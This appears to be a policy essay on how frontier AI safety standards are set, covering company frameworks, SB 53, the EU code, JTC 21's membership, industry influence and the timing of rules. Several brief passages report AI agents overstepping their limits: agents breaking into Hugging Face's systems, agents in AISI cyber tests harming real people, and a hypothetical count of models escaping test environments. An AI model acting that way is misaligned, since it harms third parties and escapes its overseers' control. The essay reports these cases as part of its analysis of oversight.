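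California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. Companies therefore have a reason to include only commitments they are sure they can meet, and to put more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy that they can change at will. If many companies did this, the laws would preserve only the cautious documents.

OpenAI recently moved in the other direction, towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company had introduced them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

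Safety cases also shift the burden of proof. Under a capability threshold, a developer adds safeguards if its tests find a dangerous ability, so a poor test can make a model look safe. With a safety case, the developer has to argue that the model is safe, and a poor test leaves that argument incomplete. The benefit depends on whether anyone is willing to reject a weak case.

Barkett and colleagues suggested that if companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information. OpenAI's change fits that pattern, since it came a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, instead argued that his company changed its pause commitments because it needed flexibility.

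### The developers' case for flexibility

Amodei's defence, which Mowshowitz reproduces, rests on what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and Amodei thinks this works much better from the frontier. A company that paused alone could lose that influence. He also lists steps that Anthropic has taken at some disadvantage to itself, including strong biological safeguards and support for SB 53.

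According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI believes that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It wants companies to agree on shared limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to adopt safeguards that already have broad support, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as models become more capable.

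Flexibility is easiest to defend for test methods. Models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests no longer distinguish a capable model from a more dangerous one. A law that named those tests in 2025 would already be out of date.

The argument is much weaker for a commitment to stop. Such a commitment matters only when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, so a company that can withdraw it when the stakes rise has promised very little. Shared limits could reduce what a company loses by stopping, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or what a company must show to pass it. Until governments or companies agree on both, abandoning unilateral commitments removes one protection before another is in place.

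A framework can affect what a company does even if the company can change it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards. OpenAI could have rewritten the threshold first, but it applied the one it had published.

### What is becoming fixed?

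The form of developers' safety documentation is settling fastest. The EU and three American states now expect a developer to publish a safety framework, describe its thresholds and report on its assessments. A developer that wanted to drop thresholds entirely would have to deal with several sets of rules, even if it had a better method. But developers can still add to what the rules expect, as OpenAI did when it introduced safety cases without waiting for any rule to change.

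The rules only partly settle which risks are covered. The EU code includes models that create or improve other AI models under its "loss of control" category, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not list automated AI research. Companies can add risks to their own frameworks more easily than legislatures can amend a definition, so the laws are more likely to fall behind than the frameworks.

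Apart from the EU code's security minimum, the rules hardly fix how safe developers must be. Developers set most of that level themselves and can lower it. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify changes to its framework, but does not prohibit changes that weaken it. The EU code requires a revised framework to still be state of the art, which should make some changes harder to defend. For now, the greater danger is that companies will weaken a commitment before any rule has made it binding.

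This evidence is early, because officials have been able to enforce these rules only since 2026. There is no clear example yet of a developer keeping a worse safety method because one of these rules required it. A better test would come if a developer offered a thorough safety case instead of capability thresholds and a regulator still required the thresholds.

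## Who decides which practice becomes the standard?

Companies supply much of the expertise for AI standards and may supply most of the people on some committees. Their involvement doesn't necessarily make a standard weak, since two boiler manufacturers helped write the boiler code. It matters more who writes the first draft and whether someone with different interests has to approve the result.

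### Two committees and a code

ISO and the IEC have a joint committee on AI, called SC 42. Countries belong to it through their national standards bodies, which appoint experts to working groups. The experts write a draft and the countries vote on it. A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

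*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. These leaders, known as convenors, judge whether their group has reached consensus.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up an AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. It is writing harmonised standards for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as those that schools, employers and courts use. If the Commission asks for a harmonised standard on frontier models, JTC 21 would be an obvious candidate to write it.

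JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. Anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body, and then the national bodies vote. Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. At the end, the Commission decides whether the standard satisfies the law.

The EU code of practice had no such committee. Independent experts led the drafting, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the process. But the companies that make the models had workshops with the experts that other groups did not attend. In January 2025, after the first draft, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that these companies would do most of the work. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, it later accused large technology companies of weakening the rules.

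The finished safety chapter only partly fits that account. It lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, which suits the companies, but other requirements go further than most of their frameworks did. The companies did not write the code, though they had privileged access to the people who did.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The group therefore compiled its own list of 143 names. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom other members had clearly described as taking part and a few more from sources such as conference profiles.

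| Whom they represented | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the committee. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European companies had only one person on it, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

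The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry had a majority and defended this as natural for highly technical work. It also said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the count had missed at least a quarter of them.

In February 2026 the European Commission gave a different picture to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. CEN and CENELEC sent their own statement, which described their rules, website and newsletter but gave no breakdown of members.

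Neither count establishes the corporate share of JTC 21's membership. If the committee had exactly 200 members, that share would be between 39 per cent (if none of the 57 people whom Corporate Europe Observatory missed worked for a corporation or consultancy) and 68 per cent (if all of them did). The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or whether some consultants called themselves independent.

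A head count is also a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. The national committees decide how their countries vote, and industry is strong there too. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and in the UK only two of 89 came from civil society.

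Organizations other than large companies also lead some of the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group that sent out the questionnaire. Both receive EU money to take part, but neither can vote on the final text.

### How a company shapes a draft

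A company usually pays a fee to join a national standards body, and also pays its experts' salaries and travel. In *The Anatomy of a Dysfunctional Standards Body*, a hostile set of slides about the IETF, Gutmann estimates that sending one employee to one meeting costs about 10,000 Australian dollars. A large company can afford several such trips a year, while a charity may have one person following a dozen standards.

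A company with offices in several countries can also join several national committees. One expert described people from seven countries making similar points, which looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". Consultants make this harder to detect because they don't have to say publicly who pays them.

The first draft of a standard may matter more than the number of participants. Kris Shrishak, a researcher with many years in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a project often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it. The policy then becomes the reference practice, although nobody has compared it with the alternatives. Anyone who wants something stricter has to argue for a change.

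Committees may also leave a subject out of a standard when there is no practice to copy. The AI Act lets developers use sensitive personal data to correct bias under certain conditions. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport explains that his working group did not standardise this, partly because of a "lack of prior art" and partly because the committee lacked the relevant knowledge. For frontier models, much of the knowledge a committee would need is in the developers' unpublished test results. A committee that wanted to set a maximum success rate for attacks on safeguards would depend on the developers for data, much as the committee on workplace exposure limits depended on chemical companies.

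An argument over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows both the advantage of writing the first draft and a limit to that advantage. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and also edited JTC 21's work on the same subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt the standard. But it deals with risks to the organisation rather than the risks to people's health, safety and rights that concern the AI Act, so a company using it could have weighed harm to people against lost profit.

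The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. JTC 21's members agreed to go through it line by line, keep what fitted and write the rest themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory estimates that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The outside review prevented a weak document from gaining legal force, but companies had no harmonised standard to follow in the meantime.

Open participation doesn't remove these advantages. Anyone can join an IETF mailing list, but Gutmann complains that important decisions are made at meetings. He proposed a simple fix to the order in which TLS encrypted a message and added its tamper check. The working group discussed it at a meeting without his knowledge, and the organisers reported that nobody in the room supported it, although some people on the mailing list did. By his account, objections stopped only after he called for a vote of no confidence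 in the group's chairs. Gutmann is an angry critic describing his own proposal, but the IETF eventually published it.

### Measuring the effect of commercial interests

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), the economist Simcoe used the IETF's open records to measure how commercial interests affected its work. He examined 2,601 proposals that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Over that period the internet went from a largely academic project to a business, and the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

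Simcoe estimated each group's commercial share by counting the .com and .net addresses on its mailing list. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He then looked at how long each group took to agree on a proposal.

Commercial groups may also have worked on harder problems, so simply comparing them with other groups could have misled Simcoe. He therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental documents to estimate how long a group would take without a commercial conflict. These documents go through the same publication process as standards, but the IETF does not endorse them, so companies have much less to win by fighting over them.

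Here is an invented example of the calculation:

| Average time to agreement | Group with 50% private-sector members | Group with 80% private-sector members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without endorsement | 500 days | 550 days | 50 days |
| Standards | 650 days | 934 days | 284 days |

The more commercial group takes 50 days longer even when little is at stake, so those days probably reflect harder problems or slower administration. Subtracting them from 284 leaves 234 days as the estimated effect of commercial conflict.

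These numbers match Simcoe's main result. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days, so a 30-point increase added about eight months. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer. Simcoe thought this might be because those authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

The method depends on the two types of document being comparable. A group might have given up on a controversial standard and published it without endorsement, which would make the groups look less divided than they were. Simcoe checked for this by counting formal requirement words, such as "must" and "shall", in the first version of each proposal to see which type it was meant to be.

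Some delay is useful, because a committee may find a better design while it argues. In Simcoe's theory, delay becomes excessive when companies hold out for their own technology and can't easily compensate those whose technology loses. He measured how long the IETF took to set standards, not how good they were, so his results don't show that commercial members made the standards less secure.

They also concern companies that wanted different things. If the established companies in a field all benefit from the same weak safety requirement, they may agree on it quickly. The speed of progress is therefore not a reliable sign of whether industry influenced a standard.

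### The cigarette-testing machine

Tobacco companies shared an interest in how ISO measured cigarettes. In ISO's method, a machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute and collects the tar and nicotine from the smoke. The results are easy to reproduce, but they don't show how much a person inhales.

Many "light" cigarettes have holes in the filter that let in air to dilute the smoke. The testing machine leaves these holes open, but smokers often cover them with their lips or fingers. Smokers also take larger or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they are used to. A cigarette that produced little tar in the laboratory could therefore deliver much more to a smoker.

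Bialous and Yach, two public health researchers, studied industry documents made public through lawsuits. They concluded in 2001 that tobacco companies had a major role in ISO's tobacco standards through CORESTA, an industry research organisation. CORESTA's scientists supplied much of the evidence and suggested methods that ISO later adopted.

Canada's health ministry developed a stricter test, which covers the filter holes and takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds. Its machine draws 110 millilitres a minute, compared with 35 under the ISO method. But EU law still uses the ISO method for its limit of 10 milligrams of tar per cigarette.

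People smoke differently, so no single machine setting can represent them all. The ISO method was meant to compare cigarettes under the same conditions. But even the comparisons could mislead, because leaving the holes open made the cigarettes with the most holes look better than they were. An AI test would have a similar flaw if it fixed how hard a tester could try. A model that refuses a hundred standard requests may still help somebody who keeps rewording them.

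### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three frontier developers want to set up their own standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and staff.

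Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which draws on reporting by The Information, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

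They tentatively named the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have four main tasks:

- Support outside testing of models before release.
- Set rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
- Specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made.
- Certify independent auditors.

The third task would make the companies' existing promises the starting point for a standard. The planners were also discussing whether the body should test models itself, because the government centre that already does some testing may lack the resources to do enough.

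Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported on 28 September that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not announced its enforcement powers. It was also unclear how the authority would fit with the shared standards they promised to work on under the White House accord, which they signed on 29 September.

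Without federal oversight, the plan differs from FINRA in an important way. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | The SEC | None planned |
| Membership | The law requires it for most firms that trade securities for the public | Undecided |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most changes | No public approval planned |
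| Penalties | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with appeals to the SEC | Not announced |

A brokerage firm that FINRA expels generally can't keep dealing with the public, but a frontier developer that disliked the new body's decision could apparently leave and keep releasing models. The SEC can also reject a FINRA rule that is too weak or unfair to smaller firms, while nobody would have the job of reviewing the new body's rules that way.

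Supporters can argue that relying on a voluntary body is better than waiting for a government that has not acted. The three companies know which tests are practical, and common rules for reporting incidents would help them learn from one another's failures. Certification could make it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified auditor.

Critics doubt that this would change much. Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' existing industry body, thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations mainly to respond to public concern. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testers can find problems but can't make companies fix them, so there must also be a duty to correct failures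 and a way to report them to people outside the company.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his competitors writing them. Cohere has a commercial interest in this objection, but its own framework concentrates on different risks, which a standard based on the three largest developers' promises could easily leave out.

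The cost of meeting a standard can also burden small developers more than large ones. If outside tests and audits cost every developer $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of it on them, and one with $20 million would spend 10 per cent. California's law avoids much of this problem by exempting developers with lower revenue from its main duties.

An exemption based on revenue would not help a large company that publishes its models' weights. Closed developers can watch how people use a model, block suspicious customers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer that has released the weights can't do any of this for copies on other people's computers. A standard that required these safeguards would in effect prohibit open-weight models above the threshold.

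A standard could instead specify a result, such as a minimum amount of expert effort needed to get dangerous help from a model. An open-weight developer might meet it by removing dangerous material from the training data. But some open-weight models would fail, because people who have the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. A standard that burdens mainly open-weight developers may therefore reflect a real difference in risk, and judging whether it is unfair would require evidence about that risk.

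The new body was not expected to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, though it might later if their models became capable enough. These developers would avoid the costs at first, but could later face rules their competitors had written without them.

Cooperation between competitors also carries legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

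The lawsuit is about the pace of development, not the proposed standards body, but a body run by competitors could face similar accusations if it delayed releases across the industry or set conditions that kept smaller companies out. A public supervisor would also help because it could check whether a rule that harmed competitors was necessary for safety.

### Keeping the experts without giving them control

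The Commission defends industry participation mainly by arguing that standards writers need to know how the technology works. Companies are also the main users of the finished standards. Without companies' input, a committee could demand a test that nobody can run.

But people other than developers can also bring technical knowledge to setting a standard. The boiler committee, for example, could draw on an insurance engineer. AI has few outsiders with comparable knowledge, and even METR's reviewers depended on Anthropic for access to unpublished evidence.

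One remedy is to pay for public-interest representatives. The EU gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. That money covers standards of every kind, from toys to software. Most of the experts consulted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, still saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participating meaningfully in JTC 21. More money would help these organisations attend meetings, but they would also need access to the companies' data, people who can run tests, and preferably a vote.

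Governments could also take over more of the drafting. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal for a "twin track", in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws. Standards bodies could still handle questions such as whether two products work together. The AI Act already lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so but said it would reconsider if JTC 21's standards proved inadequate.

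Officials may lack practical experience, but the Commission has some capacity for this work. In February 2025, about a dozen of its officials and scientists reviewed every draft that JTC 21 had produced and found problems such as requirements with the wrong level of detail. Appointing independent experts to write the text, as the Commission did for the code of practice, is another way to draw on companies' knowledge without letting them do the drafting.

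Disclosure would be the easiest remedy. Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its members' affiliations, and wants consultants to name their clients. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also restricts what members can reveal about who else took part.

The Commission objected that applying its expert-group rules to JTC 21 would require members to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI systems. That is a good argument against excluding people with an interest, but they could still be required to declare it. A Microsoft employee could state that she works for Microsoft and still take part. The Commission's other objections, which concern privacy, copyright and the standards bodies' business model, might justify withholding some documents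 but hardly explain why the public can't know which companies are represented.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the complaint in November (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found no maladministration and thought that the Commission reviewed the substance of standards properly, but she encouraged it to push the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission may soon be better able to do that, since *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that it has proposed a new regulation on standards that includes transparency and inclusivity requirements.

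## When should an AI safety practice be standardised?

A committee that writes an AI safety standard early has little experience to draw on, but if it starts late, developers may have already settled on a worse practice.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He recommended choosing options that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be mistakes, as he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

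Most AI safety procedures are still cheap to correct in this sense, but the release of a model's weights is not.

### Codifying today's best practice

OpenAI wants governments to start with safeguards that already have broad support, so that the perfect does not "become the enemy of good". A government that waits for the ideal rule could also miss a political opening. For example, Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its first blueprint for a federal law the day after a White House executive order on AI and alongside a bipartisan draft bill.

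The main advantage of standardising an existing safety practice is that the rule also binds developers that haven't adopted it. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included tests meant to bring out everything a model can do. A law requiring such tests would cover the other five companies at once, without anyone having to invent new ones.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) combines this approach with more government control. Microsoft wants officials to build on practices "already emerging across industry" but keep authority over the requirements. It also wants a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release.

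A safeguard with broad support is usually one that companies lagging on safety don't much mind. If five companies object to thorough testing, a rule based on consensus will probably leave it out. To bind those five, somebody has to require the better companies' practice despite the objections, as Congress did for air pollution.

### Leaving unsettled methods to quicker organisations

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. They used bias in language models as their test case because it is a relatively mature problem, at least for older kinds of AI.

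Researchers can check a program that accepts or rejects job applicants for discrimination by comparing acceptance rates. Under a US rule of thumb, a group's rate may indicate discrimination if it is less than four-fifths of the most favoured group's. If the program accepts 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, which is below that threshold. But a language model that writes about people has no acceptance rate, so much of the older work doesn't apply to it. One interviewee added that using a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal in the UK.

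Roberts and Ziosi conclude that traditional bodies such as ISO should standardise "trailing-edge" (well-established) matters, such as how a company manages its risks. They say quicker organisations should handle "leading-edge" methods, such as the latest ways of testing a model. For example, an ISO standard could require developers to test for dangerous outputs, and the industry consortium MLCommons could supply the test and update it without waiting for ISO.

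Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing ISO, as the IETF in effect did for internet standards. But companies needed common internet standards for their products to work together. AI safety standards mainly protect other people, so companies have less reason to write strong ones without outside pressure. ISO could also make more use of its fast-track procedures, one of which lets an outside organisation submit a ready-made specification. They think these procedures are still too slow for AI, and that the lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

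Including more charities and small companies would make a standard more representative, but could also delay it. Several interviewees described newcomers reopening questions that a committee had almost settled.

Under the proposed division of labour, ISO might require "a test" and leave a consortium to choose which one. The consortium would then largely determine the level of safety. Some of the quicker organisations are close to the developers, and one, the Frontier Model Forum, belongs to them. Government AI institutes are more independent, but Roberts and Ziosi found that their links with ISO's AI committee appeared weak.

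### Gathering evidence before setting requirements

Ziosi also contributed, with Scott Singer and others, to *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report on California's SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Officials may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

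Their answer is to use the first law to collect evidence for later ones. Suppose that after two years, California has reports of 20 incidents in which a model escaped from a test environment, and in 16 of them the model had live internet access. Lawmakers would then have a good reason to restrict internet access during tests, a rule they might not have thought of when they passed the first law.

This depends on someone being able to check what companies disclose. Brundage et al. (2026) warned that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Honest incident reports would be useful, but if the worst-run companies notice or report fewer incidents, their records will look the best.

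Disclosure rules can also outlast their purpose. Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices, including which companies the rules cover and how detailed a framework must be, to shape how it manages risks "for years to come". A badly designed reporting form does less harm than a badly chosen exposure limit, but officials could still end up collecting the wrong data for years.

### Setting requirements ahead of practice

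An unsigned American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would take these decisions away from companies. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

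Federal examiners would also work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, and review safeguards while models were still in development. The proposal compares them to the Pentagon staff who oversee production inside weapons factories. Today, outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong.

One of the proposal's precedents is the set of biosafety levels for laboratories. But American health agencies first published those levels in 1984, when scientists had been handling dangerous microbes for decades, so the agencies could draw on a lot of existing practice. Six months is very little time to develop similar levels for AI. Agencies in such a hurry might copy the companies' own thresholds, much as OSHA copied a private list of exposure limits, and the result would be an after-the-fact standard issued by the government. They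 could at least choose the strictest of the companies' thresholds, and the examiners would give them evidence for improving on these.

The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has also called for a stronger government role. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, a legal right to examine models and a power to stop. Several of the missing items are powers rather than technical methods, so it is easier to decide when to introduce them. A government can give itself the right to inspect a model before anyone knows the best way to test it, and that right will remain useful after the tests become obsolete.

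### Britain's plan to start with best practice

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, is taking a more gradual route. In September 2026 the Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the institute's part in this. The institute will work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements.

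The institute believes that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It considers new technical practices and controls the most urgent need because risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. A company that relies on a thorough check just before release would miss these early risks.

The institute had recently had a problem of this kind itself. During a test of hacking ability, it gave AI agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a few runs they took action against real people. It reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes:

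- Tighter controls on internet access.
- Monitoring of tests while they run.
- A review of how it designs tests and the environments they run in.

By 1 October the institute was able to resume most of its testing. New controls were therefore working within about two months of the report, partly because it did not have to persuade a committee of competing companies. The speed doesn't show that the controls are good enough, and the institute acknowledged that work remained. Still, other organisations can copy or criticise the controls now, before anyone writes a formal standard.

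The plan's weakness is that laggards can ignore it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. Companies that cooperate will help shape best practice, but the least careful have little reason to take part. If a standards body later adopts the result, participants may already have made the important choices in a voluntary process that few outsiders followed.

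The institute also belongs to an international network whose members include France, Japan, Kenya and the United States. Governments set up the network in 2024. It completed its first guidance on testing in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Even a body outside the traditional standards system can therefore take a while to agree on guidance.

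### Drafting times and AI progress

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR measures it largely on software tasks.

At that rate, a three-year drafting period would contain ten doublings, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The table gives the same calculation for shorter periods.

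| Document | Drafting time | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard levels in the unsigned proposal | 6 months (planned) | 3 times |
| EU code of practice | About 9 months | 6 times |
| ISO standard, shortest track | 18 months | 32 times |
| ISO standard, middle track | 24 months | About 100 times |
| ISO standard, longest track | 36 months | About 1,000 times |

METR put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. A thousandfold increase would take it to nearly 14 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. But a committee that had started work in March 2025, when the horizon was about an hour, and finished in November 2026 would already have faced a large change. METR did use newer and harder tasks for the later figure.

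Drafting time is a much bigger problem for tests and capability thresholds than for rules on reporting, record-keeping or whistleblower protection. Models become more capable while a standard is being drafted, so a list of fifty programming tasks that a dangerous model should be able to complete might be useless before the committee votes on it. A rule that a company must report an incident within 15 days still works just as well.

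In the EU, late standards have threatened to delay the protection that the AI Act was supposed to provide. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards by April 2025 to support the Act's rules on high-risk systems. They missed the deadline, partly because of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, by up to 16 months because the standards and other support weren't ready.

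The code of practice for general-purpose models took much less time to write. Independent experts began work in September 2024 and finished in July 2025. They didn't need national standards bodies to agree, and they avoided one of the hardest arguments by letting each company set its own acceptable level of risk.

### When is an early standard worth having?

Much of the disagreement over timing is about how much harm a wrong early standard would do, how much harm delay would do, and how long a temporary rule lasts. Suppose weak safeguards cause 10 units of harm a year. A rule based on today's practice would reduce this to 6. A better rule would reduce it to 2 but take two years to write. The early rule might hinder the better one, because officials would think they had already dealt with the problem.

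| Years until the better rule replaces the early one | Total harm with the early rule | Total harm over the same period if officials wait two years for the better rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 60 | 36 |

The early rule is worth having if the better one replaces it within four years. If it lasts longer, waiting would have been safer.

Officials have to replace a less effective early rule sooner. If the rule reduced the harm only to 9 units a year, they would need to replace it within about two years and three months. When delay is more harmful, the early rule can stay in place longer. If the harm without any rule were 20 units a year, the early rule could last nine years before waiting became the better choice.

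People who want to codify current practice tend to think that delay is harmful and that governments will revise the rules. Singer and colleagues worry more that an ineffective practice will become entrenched. Roberts and Ziosi propose keeping technical methods out of documents that are slow to change, which would let bad ones be replaced sooner. Supporters of government requirements think current practice is too weak to be much use even as a temporary rule.

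OSHA's 1971 exposure limits show how long a temporary rule can last. But they also give reason to doubt that waiting would produce a better rule in two years, since most of those chemicals would probably have had no federal limit otherwise. A government that is bad at revising rules may be just as bad at writing the first one. If waiting means no rule ever arrives, the early rule in the example prevents 4 units of harm every year for as long as it lasts.

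Harm is also steady in the example, while a catastrophe might not happen for years and then do enormous damage. Waiting for evidence makes sense when small accidents reveal what is wrong, but much less sense when the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself.

The best time also depends on the practice. Incident reporting is a good candidate for an early rule because mistakes in the rule would do fairly little harm and the reports help officials write later rules. Safeguards for releasing model weights also need to come early, because a company can't undo a release. Specific tests should go into documents that are quick to replace.

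It is harder to say whether safety cases are ready to be standardised. In September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It expected its own guidelines for these documents to change, and was already working on a framework to codify them. A law could require a safety case now without specifying its contents, but officials would need enough expertise to recognise a bad one.

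## How have safety standards been revised, and could AI standards be?

An imperfect early standard does less harm if somebody replaces it soon. Other fields have four main ways of doing this: revising a standard on a fixed cycle, giving it an expiry date, letting treaty members tighten it by vote, and issuing orders after an accident. Each has sometimes worked, but each has also left people exposed to a known danger for longer than necessary.

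### A new electrical code every three years

The National Electrical Code sets rules for wiring buildings safely in the United States. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private non-profit, publishes a new edition every three years. Because revisions happen on a fixed schedule, nobody has to prove first that the old edition is failing.

RVIA's *2029 NEC® Revision Cycle*, a timetable from the recreational vehicle makers' trade association, gives the dates for the 2026 edition of the National Electrical Code. Anyone could propose a change between January and September 2023. Panels of experts met in January 2024 to work on a first draft, which came out in July. The public had until late August to comment, the panels met again in October, and the second draft followed in March 2025. The finished code came out in August 2025, according to EC&M's *Unpacking Key Revisions to the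 2026 NEC*, more than two and a half years after the process began.

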